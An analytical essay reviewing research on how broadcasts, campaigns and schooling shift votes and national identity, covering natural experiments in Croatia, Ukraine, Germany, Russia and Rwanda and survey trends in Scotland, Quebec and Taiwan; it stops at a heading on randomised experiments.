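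The best evidence that the annexation of Crimea itself raised support for Russia's leaders comes from an experiment by the political scientist Timothy Frye, described in an article that The Moscow Times republished. The West imposed sanctions on Russia within days of the seizure, so it was unclear from the timing whether Russians were rallying against the sanctions or in favour of the annexation. In surveys in late 2016 and early 2017, Frye reminded some respondents of the sanctions before asking them to rate their leaders, and this made no difference. He told another group that the sanctions were a response to the annexation, and that group rated the government significantly higher. Even people who had been sceptical of Putin mostly responded this way.

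Frye's respondents had heard about Crimea from state television for almost three years, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the annexation from the effect of the way broadcasters presented it. Few Russians had seen the takeover themselves, and television presented it as an almost bloodless reunion. Independent coverage of the occupation might have produced a smaller rally.

Russians were much less enthusiastic about Donbas, however, even though state television was also saying that people there needed protection. Good Authority's *Russians supported Putin's moves in Crimea in 2014* (2021) attributes the popularity of annexing Crimea partly to how few people died in it. In May 2014, only 31 percent of Russians favoured sending troops or other direct military aid to eastern Ukraine, and this fell to 20 percent by August 2015. A later survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs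 found that 62 percent supported the annexation of Crimea, but only 29 percent wanted Russia to annex Donetsk and Luhansk. The comparison is imperfect because the Kremlin did not campaign for annexing Donbas in those years as it had for Crimea. Still, fear of a war with many casualties probably explains much of the difference.

The new support was also fairly narrow. PONARS Eurasia's *A New Wave of Russian Nationalism* compares national surveys from May 2013 and November 2014 and finds that Russians rallied around Putin personally, but their wider outlook did not change lastingly. Over the same period they became more worried about economic and social problems. The share of Russians who thought the country was going in the right direction rose from 40 percent in November 2013 to 64 percent in August 2014, then fell back to 46 percent by June 2018. That year the government proposed raising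 the retirement age, and Putin's approval dropped sharply even though the Kremlin still controlled television.

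## Natural experiments with radio and television

The survey by Maschmeyer and colleagues could not determine whether television had persuaded Ukrainian viewers or attracted people who already agreed with it. Since the late 2000s, economists and political scientists have avoided this problem with natural experiments based on terrain. A ridge can block a signal, so one village receives a station clearly while the next, with similar people and a similar history, receives only noise. The villagers did not choose where the ridge was, so researchers can treat access to the broadcast as almost random.

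### How terrain stands in for a lottery

Researchers start with a list of transmitters and the position, height and power of each. They feed the list into a model of how radio waves weaken over distance and behind hills, which gives a signal strength for every village. They then compare villages with an equation such as

v = a + b × s + c × X + e

where v is a party's share of the village's vote, s is the strength of the signal, and X stands for other known facts about the village, such as its population and its distance from the border. The remaining term, e, covers everything unknown. The number they want is b, the change in the vote that goes with better reception.

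Radio and television reception is not random, because villages near a transmitter tend to be near a town or a border, which could affect how people vote. Some researchers therefore also calculate the signal each village would receive if the land were flat. If two villages would have the same signal on flat land but one has a worse signal in practice, the hills between it and the transmitter account for the difference.

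These studies rely on three assumptions. Hills must affect votes only by blocking the broadcast, and this assumption fails if hills also made villages poorer or kept an army out. Villages without a signal must not pick up the message from neighbours who have one, or the comparison will understate the broadcast's effect. And the broadcaster must not have placed its transmitters to reach people it already expected to win over.

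In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) studied Croatian villages near Serbia, some of which receive Serbian public radio. They checked reception with an ordinary receiver in 139 villages and calculated signal strength for all 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. The receiver checks pick up small local differences but introduce errors, while the calculations cover more villages less precisely.

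In the 139 villages, reception was unrelated to distance from the border, experience of the war of the 1990s or the size of the Serb minority. The calculated signal varied with distance and population, but the estimated effect stayed the same or grew when the economists adjusted for these. Radio from Hungary also reaches some Croatian villages, but few Croats understand Hungarian, and villages that received it voted no differently. Villages with good reception of two popular Croatian stations didn't vote more for nationalists either. If some feature of the landscape had produced both good reception and nationalism, villages that received the Hungarian or Croatian stations should also have voted more for nationalists, as those that received Serbian radio did.

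Unknown differences between the villages could still explain the result, though this seems less likely because the known differences, if anything, predicted less nationalist voting where Serbian radio was available. The unknown ones would need to have the opposite effect.

### Broadcasts from across a border

The Croatian villages lie in a region that Serbian forces occupied in the early 1990s. A decade after the war, Serbia's public stations still had an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity. Croats could easily understand the broadcasts, and many listened, partly for songs from Yugoslav times. Among people who said they could receive Serbian radio, 78 percent listened at least occasionally.

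Extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes in the 2007 parliamentary election where Serbian radio was available, and graffiti insulting Serbs were more common. The effect on votes was larger where reception was better. The broadcasts presumably stirred Serbian nationalism in Serbia, but in Croatia they stirred Croatian nationalism. DellaVigna and colleagues think the effect in Croatia was unintended, since a station aiming at Croats would have put its transmitters closer to the border.

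They put the persuasion rate at 3 to 4 percent, towards the low end of estimates for media that reach their intended audience. "Persuasion" is an awkward term here, because the Serbian presenters were not asking Croats to vote for Croatian extremists. The rate measures the share of listeners whom the broadcasts provoked into doing so. The moderate nationalist party lost votes, and in some versions of the analysis the social democrats gained, so the electorate became more polarised.

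To find out why, the economists ran a small experiment with 80 ethnic Croatian students in Vukovar, a city that Serbian forces had besieged in 1991. One group heard only Croatian radio, another heard Croatian radio and Serbian public radio, and the third heard Croatian radio and B92, a private Serbian station with a more neutral attitude to Croats. Both groups that heard Serbian stations became more hostile to Serbs, and the public-radio group changed most. Attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. The economists concluded that hostile content mattered more than a reminder that the former enemy was nearby. Support for extreme parties also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with fewer than 30 students in each group.

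Russian television did have a message for its Ukrainian audience. Before Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, analogue broadcasts of Russian channels reached some settlements across the border but not others nearby. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, estimated that the availability of these channels substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. They combined precinct-level election results with a survey of what people watched, thought and voted for.

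Russian television had the most effect on people who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. It was less effective on people with strong pro-Western views and pushed some of them further away. Overall support for pro-Russian candidates rose because the area had long leaned towards them. The survey also showed a change in attitudes, so the channels did more than persuade existing supporters to turn out. On this evidence, viewers who already agree with a broadcaster do not seem to mind its bias. Peisakhin and Rozenas were answering critics who believed that conspicuous bias makes a broadcaster largely ineffective.

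#### West German television in the East

West German television reached most of communist East Germany and was more popular than the state channels. Many scholars thought it had helped bring down the regime by showing viewers the freedom and wealth they lacked. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tested this using the district of Dresden in the south-east, where distance and hills largely blocked the signal.

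Kern and Hainmueller's data came from a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989. An official research institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to groups in schools, universities and firms, and collected them in a sealed urn. Some respondents may still have hidden their views, but this would distort the comparison between people with and without West German television only if one group hid more than the other.

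Even where the signal was good, some people never watched, and a few people in poorly served areas did. The two researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a method that relies only on the differences in viewing that came from geography. In its simplest form, the effect of watching is

(Y1 − Y0) / (D1 − D0)

where Y1 and Y0 are the average levels of support for the regime in areas with and without the signal, and D1 and D0 are the shares who watched. Suppose that 90 percent watched in well-served areas and 10 percent in Dresden, and that support was 50 percent in the former and 44 percent in Dresden. The effect of watching would then be 6 divided by 0.8, or 7.5 points. These figures are invented, but the real difference ran in the same direction. East Germans who could watch Western television were more satisfied with life and more supportive of the regime.

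Kern and Hainmueller considered two explanations. One was that West German programmes showed crime, drug abuse and unemployment, which could have made socialism look better. The other, which they found more likely, was that viewers mainly wanted entertainment, and it made a dull and restricted life easier to bear. Applications for exit visas, a riskier way to express discontent than a questionnaire, fitted the same regional pattern. Archives also show that East German leaders knew television could have a calming effect.

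The study's weakness is that its comparison rests largely on one part of the country. Thousands of people answered the survey, but a larger sample would not help if Dresden differed from other districts for reasons unrelated to the broadcasts. The survey also covered young people, at a time when few people expected the regime to fall. The study is still good evidence against the common assumption that a broadcast affects its audience the way its makers or their governments hope.

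### Who controls the transmitter

Broadcasters within a country can have larger effects, especially when voters have few settled opinions. During Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. In a 2011 article in the *American Economic Review*, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared areas that could receive NTV with areas that couldn't. NTV had taken over the transmitters of an old educational channel, so their locations reflected Soviet planning more than the politics of 1999.

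The economists estimated that access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition even when the economists controlled for how they had intended to vote a month before.

Unity won about 23 percent nationally. If NTV had the same effect everywhere it reached, Unity won about 21 percent in those areas and would have won about 30 percent there without the channel. Unity therefore lost about three in ten of its potential voters there because of NTV, and the rate among people who watched must have been higher. Even three in ten is far above the 3 to 4 percent in Croatia. One likely reason is that Unity was only a few months old, so hardly anyone had a long-standing loyalty to it. Voters attached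 to a nation or a country for decades would be harder to persuade.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Maja Adena and colleagues, 2015) examines a rare case in which the message changed while the transmitters stayed the same. From 1929 the democratic government put pro-government news on the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the radio, and in the election of 5 March places with good reception shifted towards the Nazis. A fixed feature of those places, such as wealth or religion, could not easily explain why good reception first hurt the party and then helped it.

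Once in power, the Nazis also used radio to recruit party members and incite hostility to Jews. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations in places with a long history of antisemitism, but fewer where antisemitism had been weak.

Before 1933 the Nazi party relied heavily on rallies instead of radio. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Over those years the Nazi vote rose from under 3 percent to more than 37 percent, which made the speeches look very effective.

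The Nazi party chose where Hitler spoke, so accidents of geography did not determine which areas he visited. Selb and Munzert therefore predicted how likely he was to visit each area from factors such as its size, earlier support for the party and distance to an airfield. They matched areas he visited with areas that had been about as likely to receive a visit, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in each. They excluded neighbouring areas from the comparison group because people there might have travelled to a rally or heard about it from friends.

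Hitler's speeches made a negligible difference in the parliamentary elections. The only clear gain came in the presidential runoff of April 1932, after a very short campaign in which his 84-year-old opponent, Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. The gain was one to two percentage points in areas where Hitler held rallies, according to IFLScience, and he lost the election by about 16 points.

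Earlier, smaller studies had mixed results. Selb and Munzert describe one that found a link between local Nazi events and the party's gains in the state of Hesse, and another that found no effect from Hitler's intense campaign in the small state of Lippe in January 1933. Newspapers across Germany reported on Hitler's tours, and Selb and Munzert's comparison between areas would miss any votes those reports won equally everywhere. Even so, the speeches did not convert the places where people heard them, contrary to what contemporaries thought.

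### Violence and identity in Rwanda

Two studies from Rwanda measured outcomes more serious than ordinary election results. In 1994 extremists in the government, army and militias organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM urged its listeners to take part. Reception varied sharply between villages because Rwanda is hilly. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 percent of participation, to the station.

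He also found that the station increased militia violence in villages near those that received it, and that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Militias needed enough men to act, so recruits in one village could encourage men in the next. In a territorial conflict, a broadcast might therefore start an armed movement by persuading people in only a few places.

Gordon Danning challenged the estimate in a 2018 article in *Civil Wars*. He argued that calculated coverage doesn't reliably show who could hear RTLM, and that researchers should check it against qualitative evidence about the station and its audience. If the map of reception is wrong, differences in violence between "covered" and "uncovered" villages may have another cause. The political scientist Scott Straus had already interviewed convicted perpetrators and concluded that face-to-face recruitment mattered more than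 radio for most of them. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of violence because they depend on who survived to testify. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about nine tenths of the participation would have happened without the station.

After the genocide, a new government used state radio to promote a shared Rwandan identity in place of Hutu and Tutsi ones. Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand (2019) again compared people whose radio reception differed because of hills, and ran experiments in the villages on how people treated one another. Those with better reception attached less importance to ethnicity, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them face to face.

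Blouin and Mukand's study of Rwandan radio is the best evidence here that broadcasts can change how people identify themselves, which independence movements also try to do. Rwandans have good reason to hide ethnic feeling from strangers, because the government punishes what it calls divisionism. Blouin and Mukand therefore measured behaviour as well as stated opinions, and they judged that the change was more than outward. But the government that ran the radio also ran the schools, courts and police, and it faced almost no competition on the air. A foreign state trying to win over another country's population seldom has those advantages.

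### Predisposition and backlash

The studies measure different things, so their effects do not fall on a single scale.

| Study | Message and audience | Estimated effect | What the effect seems to have depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peisakhin and Rozenas | Russian television, Ukrainians near the border, 2014 | Substantially more votes for pro-Russian parties and candidates | Earlier support for pro-Russian candidates |
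| DellaVigna and colleagues | Serbian public radio, Croatian villages, 2007 | More votes for extreme Croatian nationalists; persuasion rate 3–4% | Listeners' hostility to the broadcaster's side |
| Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya | Independent television, Russia, 1999 | Government party down 8.9 points, main opposition up 6.3 | A new party with few loyal voters |
| Adena and colleagues | German radio, before and after January 1933 | Slower Nazi growth, then Nazi gains | Who controlled the radio; local history of antisemitism |
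| Selb and Munzert | Hitler's speeches, 1927–1933 | Negligible, except 1–2 points in one runoff | A short, one-sided campaign |
| Kern and Hainmueller | West German television, young East Germans, 1988–89 | More support for the East German regime | Viewers' interest in entertainment |
| Yanagizawa-Drott | Hate radio, Rwanda, 1994 | About 10% of participation in violence (disputed) | Recruitment between neighbouring villages |
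| Blouin and Mukand | State radio, Rwanda after the genocide | Less weight on ethnicity, more trust between groups | A government with little competition |

Broadcasts can therefore shift a vote by several percentage points, but effects that large are probably not typical. Journals are more likely to publish a striking effect than a null result, and researchers tend to study broadcasts that people already believe were powerful. Selb and Munzert could more easily show that their null result mattered because so many people had assumed that Hitler's speeches won votes.

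Researchers have suspected since the 1940s that campaigns mostly work on people who already lean their way. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Europe who had seen Hitler use propaganda, surveyed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. As Selb and Munzert recount, he had feared that campaigns could manipulate the public at will, but he found that this one mainly activated voters' existing predispositions. The results from Ukraine and Nazi Germany fit his conclusion, and they also show that a message can drive some people away.

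This loss is called backlash: exposure to a message moves people away from the position it promotes. When some people move each way, the net effect of a broadcast depends on who lives in the area. Let p be the share of people predisposed to agree, g the gain in support among them, and l the loss among everyone else. The change in total support is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

Suppose a separatist channel raises support for separatism by 10 points among sympathisers and lowers it by 3 points among everyone else. Total support rises by 4.8 points where 60 percent of people are sympathisers, but falls by about one point where only 15 percent are. The two effects cancel out when sympathisers make up about 23 percent of the population. The numbers are hypothetical, but for the same reason an effect measured near the Russian border would be a bad prediction for western Ukraine, where the same programmes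 might have reduced support for Moscow.

The evidence that some people resist a message is stronger than the evidence that they move in the opposite direction. In Ukraine, Peisakhin and Rozenas found that Russian television had less effect on strongly pro-Western voters and was only "to some degree" counterproductive. Croatia offers clearer evidence of a backlash, since Serbian radio increased support for anti-Serb parties there, but its Croatian listeners were recent enemies of Serbia and not the intended audience.

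It is hard to credit a campaign with a border change, because broadcasts are most persuasive where many people already agree, and a plebiscite might have succeeded there without them. In a divided territory, broadcasts are more likely to polarise people. In *When does Russian propaganda work*, Peisakhin and Rozenas warn that Russian television pushed Ukrainians on both sides further towards the extremes. Polarisation would do little for a state that wanted a peaceful majority for union, but it might help a good deal if the state wanted unrest as a pretext for sending troops.

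### Why no study has measured a change of border

None of these studies measures a transfer of territory, partly because the method requires many places that differ in reception. Votes, graffiti and prosecutions can be measured separately in each village, but a border changes for the whole territory at once. Hundreds of Ukrainian precincts give hundreds of observations of how people voted in 2014, but only one of whether the region stayed in Ukraine. To estimate an effect on borders in the same way, researchers would need dozens of disputed territories whose reception differed by accident.

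The elections in these studies were not votes on borders either. Ukrainians who voted for pro-Russian parties in 2014 were choosing a president and members of the parliament in Kyiv, and many people in Donbas accepted Moscow's account of Crimea without wanting their own province to join Russia. A broadcast might raise the vote for a party friendly to the broadcaster by several percentage points but barely change support for secession.

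These effects are still large enough to change the result of a close plebiscite. An effect like NTV's would exceed the margins by which Newfoundland joined Canada and Montenegro left its union with Serbia, and it would have given Quebec's sovereigntists a majority in 1995. It would not quite have reversed Germany's majority in Upper Silesia. These comparisons assume that attachment to a country is as easy to change as support for a new party, which is doubtful, and that nobody campaigned on the other side.

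In February 2014, 41 percent of Crimeans wanted Ukraine and Russia to unite, but that figure already reflected years of Russian broadcasts and might have been lower without them. Terrain studies could in principle estimate this long-run effect, but so many Crimeans watched Russian channels that few places could serve as a comparison.

Of these studies, the East German one comes closest to an actual territorial change. The survey ended in February 1989, and East Germany became part of West Germany in October 1990. If West German television had made young East Germans more content with their regime, it is hard to see how it could have been slowly preparing them for unification. Kern later compared how protest spread in 1989 and found no evidence that protests started sooner or drew more people in districts with West German television. In the free election of March 1990, the alliance that wanted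 rapid unification did better in the Dresden district, which lacked West German television, than in the country as a whole. Neighbouring southern districts that received Western channels voted much the same way, so Dresden's result probably reflects the region more than the lack of television.

But one broadcast may have changed events in a way that comparing districts would not detect. On the evening of 9 November 1989, an East German official gave a muddled answer about new travel rules at a press conference. West German television reported that the border was open, and crowds gathered at the crossings in Berlin until the guards let them through. Most of them already wanted to cross, and they learned from the news that they could and that thousands of others were on their way.

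## How far opinion moves in independence campaigns and over decades

Repeated surveys can track opinion on independence across a whole country, where terrain studies fall short. Pollsters ask a new sample the same question every few months or years, which shows how much opinion moved and when. Panel surveys return to the same people, so they also show who changed their minds. Scotland, Quebec and Taiwan have some of the best records of both kinds.

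### Scotland: a two-year campaign

In October 2012 the British and Scottish governments agreed to let Scots vote on independence. On 18 September 2014, 44.7 percent voted Yes.

Since 1999, the Scottish Social Attitudes survey has asked the same question about how Scotland should be governed. Curtice and Birtwistle (2025), in *25 years of devolution in Scotland*, report that support for independence stayed between about a quarter and a third until 2012, then rose as the campaign got under way and reached 39 percent in 2015. The yearly figures in ScotCen's *From Indyref1 to Indyref2?* (2024) average about 28 percent for 1999 to 2012, so support in 2015 was about 11 points above its earlier average and 16 points above the unusually low 23 percent recorded in 2012.

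Support for Yes moved less in polls that used the Yes-or-No question on the ballot paper. *How the SNP could win the independence referendum*, from the London think tank IPPR, puts the average Yes vote at 38 percent in autumn 2013 and 41 percent that winter, leaving out undecided voters. Going from 38 percent to the final result of 44.7 percent meant winning over, on balance, about one in nine of the people who were not already on the Yes side, when the campaign needed about one in five to win.

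Pollsters disagreed about when this happened. *How YouGov told the story of the Scottish referendum campaign* (Wells 2014) describes a No lead of about 20 points for most of the campaign and a sharp move to Yes in August. But in a July interview, Democratic Audit's *Five minutes with John Curtice* (2014), Curtice said that three other companies already had Yes at around 45 to 48 percent. If those three were right, the late surge brought Yes no net gain.

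Panels suggest that few people switched sides on Scottish independence. The British Election Study interviewed around 6,000 people in February 2014 and again in June. Fieldhouse reports in *Plus ça change?* that Yes rose from 37 to 39 percent and No fell from 52 to 51. The Herald reports that 25 percent of those who had been undecided moved to Yes and 18 percent to No.

Henderson and Mitchell (2015), in *The Scottish Question, Six Months On*, followed a panel of about 3,700 people through the last weeks of the campaign. Only 48 switched from Yes to No, and 45 from No to Yes. Most of those who left Yes mentioned economic or other risks, while those who left No mentioned distrust of the government in London or the negative tone of the No campaign. Nearly two thirds of the panel said the television debates had no impact because their minds were made up. Interviews only began on 22 August, so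 the panel may have missed some of the movement that YouGov recorded.

#### Whom the campaign won over

Support for independence grew, but the campaign did not make people feel more Scottish. If anything, British identity got stronger over the same period. Curtice and Birtwistle found that the share describing themselves as Scottish fell from 85 percent in 2011 to 77 percent in 2013, and that the share who felt equally Scottish and British rose to a record 32 percent in 2014.

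Party loyalty is a better clue to why opinion moved. In 2011, when the Scottish National Party (SNP) won a majority in the Scottish Parliament, only 54 percent of its supporters wanted independence, according to NatCen, the research institute behind the survey. Many supported the party because they thought it governed well. The campaign gave these people two years of reasons to agree with a party they already liked, which is the kind of activation Lazarsfeld found in Ohio in 1940.

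The gain lasted, and independence has been the most popular option in the Social Attitudes survey since 2015, with 47 percent support in 2024. A poll for the BBC's *Why independence is still a political dividing line in Scotland* in early 2026 found 47 percent for Yes and 44 percent for No. The pro-independence blog Scot Goes Pop (2026) counted fifteen polls in 2026 up to 21 April. Yes led in nine, No led in four and two were ties. The campaign does not explain all of this support, because Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union while most Scots voted to stay. NatCen found that opinions about the EU made no difference to how people voted in 2014, but supporters of EU membership later became about three times as likely as Brexit supporters to favour independence.

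Scotland is still the strongest case for a campaign changing opinion on sovereignty. Thirteen surveys before the campaign had shown no lasting trend in support for independence, and support never returned to its old level afterwards. But the campaign was open and domestic. An elected government led one side, both sides had money and volunteers, and voters knew who was talking to them. A covert foreign operation would have none of those advantages. The rise in support also hasn't moved the border. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the Scottish Parliament could not hold another referendum without London's consent, which London has refused.

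### Quebec: three weeks in October 1995

Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, first voted on sovereignty in 1980, when 40 percent said Yes. Support passed 50 percent in polls in 1990, after the collapse of the Meech Lake Accord, a constitutional deal that would have recognised Quebec as a "distinct society". Support then fell. In September 1995, before the second referendum on 30 October, around 45 percent of decided voters supported Yes in polls.

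On 7 October the premier, Jacques Parizeau, announced that Lucien Bouchard would negotiate with Canada if Yes won. Bouchard had left the federal cabinet over Meech Lake and led the Bloc Québécois, which campaigned for sovereignty in the federal parliament. He was far more popular than Parizeau, and had lost a leg to a near-fatal infection the previous December. Within about two weeks Yes had caught up, and most of the final polls showed it slightly ahead. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien responded by promising recognition for Quebec, and tens of thousands of people rallied in Montreal for Canadian unity. No won by 50.6 to 49.4 percent, or about 54,000 votes.

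Bouchard's appointment is the obvious explanation for the surge, though the polls cannot be used to separate its effect from that of the official campaign, which had begun only six days earlier. He also had many former supporters of sovereignty to win back, and those who had favoured it in 1990, drifted away and returned in October 1995 had needed little persuasion. The ballot question tied sovereignty to an offer of partnership with Canada, which Bouchard stressed. Some Yes voters expected Quebec to remain part of Canada in some form, so his arrival may have changed what people thought they were voting for.

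A surge of about five points is many times larger than the margin. If one in 87 No voters had switched, Yes would have won, so a leader or a rally could plausibly have decided the result. It is less clear whether a Yes win would have produced a new state, because Ottawa had not promised to accept a narrow one. Support for independence later fell, and for most of the past two decades it has been between about 35 and 40 percent.

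### Taiwan: three decades of movement away from Beijing

Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, when the Nationalists, or Kuomintang (KMT), lost the Chinese civil war and moved their government to the island. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China. Since 1992 the Election Study Center at National Chengchi University in Taipei has asked people whether they consider themselves Taiwanese, Chinese or both. Each figure in the center's *Taiwanese / Chinese Identity* (2026) combines a year's surveys, except the latest, which covers only January to June.

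| Identity | 1992 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese only | 17.6% | 63.1% |
| Both | 46.4% | 30.7% |
| Chinese only | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| No response | 10.5% | 3.7% |

The 1992 figures come from Keating (2026), in *Taiwan, Identity Politics, and the Changing Status Quo*. Some of the early rise may reflect people becoming more willing to answer honestly. Martial law had ended only in 1987, and people who grew up under it may have hesitated to give a telephone interviewer the answer the KMT disliked.

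The center also asks about Taiwan's future, and opinion on this has moved much less. In 1994, about 20 percent leaned towards unification and 11 percent towards independence. In 2026, the figures were 6.9 and 26.5 percent, and about 60 percent wanted to keep the status quo. The largest group, 34.4 percent, wanted to keep it forever, according to the news report *統或獨？* (李, 2026).

The rise in Taiwanese identity was uneven. SETN's *政大最新民族認同民調！小笠原欣幸點名「鄭麗文是關鍵」結果曝光* summarises an analysis by the Japanese political scientist Yoshiyuki Ogasawara, in which the share of people identifying as Taiwanese peaked in 2014, the year students occupied parliament over a trade deal with China, fell until 2018, reached a record in 2020 and has stayed at 62 to 63 percent since. The share rose fastest in the year to June 2020, by 8.5 points to 67 percent, as Taipei Times (2020) reported. That year included Beijing's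 crackdown in Hong Kong, a presidential election in Taiwan and the start of the pandemic. The figure for the whole of 2020 was lower, at 64.3 percent.

Younger people account for much of the long-term change, but not all of it. Taipei Times (2021) reported that 80 percent of those aged 20 to 35 identified as Taiwanese. A little over half of today's adults were too young for the 1992 survey. If 80 percent of them felt Taiwanese and older people had never changed their answers, the national figure would be just over 50 percent. The actual figure is about ten points higher, and that difference must come from older people who changed their answers.

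#### Why Beijing's campaign did not reverse the trend

Beijing fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before the island's first direct presidential election in 1996, and after 2008 it offered trade and tourism as inducements. It has also courted Taiwanese politicians, businesses and media. Before the presidential election of January 2024, Microsoft's researchers linked a Chinese group to fake audio, AI-generated news presenters and memes that attacked Lai Ching-te, the candidate of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects unification. They found little sign that the material swayed opinion, and Lai won with 40 percent of the vote against two rivals.

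In April 2026 the KMT's chair, Cheng Li-wun, who calls herself Chinese, met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing. Ogasawara looked for an effect on opinion in the next survey and found none. That survey came only weeks later and included interviews from before the meeting, so it would have missed a slow effect.

Self-government probably contributed most to the rise in Taiwanese identity. People in Taiwan have elected their whole legislature since 1992 and their president since 1996, which gives them a political life separate from China's. Pressure from Beijing gave them more reason to notice the difference. Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, suggest that the 1996 election and China's missile tests help explain a jump in Taiwanese identity around 1997. They also cite research finding that growing investment in China strengthened Taiwanese identity, especially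 among unskilled workers, although Beijing hoped closer economic ties would weaken it.

Beijing has had more success discouraging formal independence with threats. More than 70 percent of the young adults in Chen and colleagues' data agreed that Taiwan should declare independence if it would not lead to war. Beijing has made declaring independence look dangerous to these people, though it has not persuaded them that they are Chinese.

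A June 2026 poll suggests that Taiwanese opinion is not settled. A foundation of experts on relations with China asked about accepting the "one China principle", Beijing's position that Taiwan belongs to China, as a precondition for talks. Focus Taiwan's *Majority reject 'one China principle,' but opposition drops* (2026) reports that most people still rejected it, but a much smaller share than before. Domino Theory reports that 52.5 percent of independent voters would accept it, compared with an average of 31.8 percent in earlier surveys. Acceptance was not correlated with identity, so people can become readier to negotiate without feeling more Chinese. Fear of war or doubts about American support could explain the change just as well as Beijing's messages. Two months later, in a poll by the government's own Mainland Affairs Council, 70 percent saw Chinese coast guard patrols east of Taiwan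 as a sign of "ill will", according to Focus Taiwan's *70% in Taiwan view Chinese coast guard patrols as 'ill will'* (2026).

### What schools added

From the 1950s to the 1980s, schools under the KMT taught history from a Chinese point of view and touched only briefly on Taiwan, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. In September 1997, new junior high school textbooks called *Knowing Taiwan* introduced a year of Taiwanese history and no longer used "our country" to mean China.

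Under the reform, children born in September 1984 or later used the new books, and older children used the old ones. Chen and colleagues compared people born up to two years on either side of that date. Among those aged 18 to 23, the new books raised the share who called themselves only Taiwanese by 18 points, from a base of 61 percent. Everyone born from September 1984 on used the new books, so the persuasion rate is 18.2 divided by the 39.2 percent who would not otherwise have called themselves only Taiwanese, or about 46 percent. Serbian radio in Croatia had a persuasion rate of 3 to 4 percent, but its listeners were not tested on the programmes as students were on the books.

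The effect appeared only among pupils who went on to academic schools, who had probably studied the books hardest. It was also concentrated in towns with fewer Hoklo, the largest ethnic group and the one most likely to identify as Taiwanese. So the books had the most effect on pupils who were less likely to identify as Taiwanese already, whereas Russian television had the most effect on viewers who already agreed with it.

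The textbooks did not clearly increase support for independence. They did raise the share of people who strongly agreed with declaring independence if there were no risk of war, by 13 points from a base of 13 percent. Chen and colleagues discuss a study by Clots-Figueras and Masella that found a stronger political effect in Catalonia, where teaching in Catalan also made people more likely to vote for Catalan regionalist parties.

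By the time these people were 24 to 33, the gap had largely closed. Taiwanese identity had risen from 71 to 83 percent among those who used the new books and from 61 to 79 percent among those who used the old ones. The reform seems to have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

Even the first result is uncertain, because few people in any national survey were born in the right months. Chen and colleagues' standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 34 points. Hong and Lyu report in *Not Always a Panacea* that the estimate changes sign if they choose the range of birth dates by a standard statistical rule, although Chen and colleagues had found it stable for ranges of 12 to 24 months. Hong and Lyu themselves studied a 2006 reform that made senior high school history more Taiwan-centred. Pupils who took the new course reported stronger Taiwanese identity, but also stronger Chinese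 identity and milder political views, possibly because the course made them curious about both identities. Schooling can probably change national identity, but a government cannot be sure in which direction.

### Fast changes and lasting ones

| Period | Place and measure | Change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks, 1995 | Quebec, Yes among decided voters | About 45% to about 50% | Fell back |
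| One year, to June 2020 | Taiwan, Taiwanese identity | Up 8.5 points | Partly fell back |
| 2012 to 2015 | Scotland, support for independence | Up 11 to 16 points | Lasted |
| 1992 to 2026 | Taiwan, Taiwanese identity | Up 45.5 points | Level since 2020 |

Leaders and events can move opinion by several points within weeks, but such gains can fade once the excitement passes. The two-year Scottish campaign left a lasting change, helped by a governing party that kept arguing for independence after losing the referendum. Taiwan's much larger change took a generation and came with free elections, new schoolbooks and a hostile neighbour. An outside campaigner can plan for short-term gains by timing messages to a vote. It is much harder to see how one could bring about a change like Taiwan's, since that would mean running the schools or the elections.

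Survey series cannot show how much each of these causes contributed, because they occurred at about the same time. In Scotland, the campaign coincided with spending cuts by a Conservative-led government that most Scots had not voted for. In Taiwan, the textbooks changed a year after the first presidential election. Surveys also measure opinion after all the campaigns have had their effect, so a small change could be the result of two strong campaigns that cancelled each other out. For the same reason, the Taiwanese figures cannot prove that Beijing's messages had no effect. The center's chart would look the same if those messages had kept Taiwanese identity ten points lower than it would otherwise have been.

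## Randomised experiments on human and AI persuasion

A randomised experiment can provide the comparison that the Taiwanese surveys lack. Researchers recruit people and randomly choose who receives a message. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party loyalty, attachment to their country and everything else, measured or not. If the groups' views then differ, the message is almost certainly the reason. In a terrain study, researchers have to argue that hills affect votes only by blocking a signal, which is unnecessary in an experiment.

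Experimenters usually give up realism to randomise. Many pay people to read or watch something they would otherwise have ignored, then ask their opinion minutes later, before a neighbour or a rival campaign can reply. They also can't assign one province to ten years of foreign television and another to none. Field experiments, which deliver the message in people's ordinary lives, are more realistic, and their effects are often much smaller.

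### Canvassers, films and a newspaper

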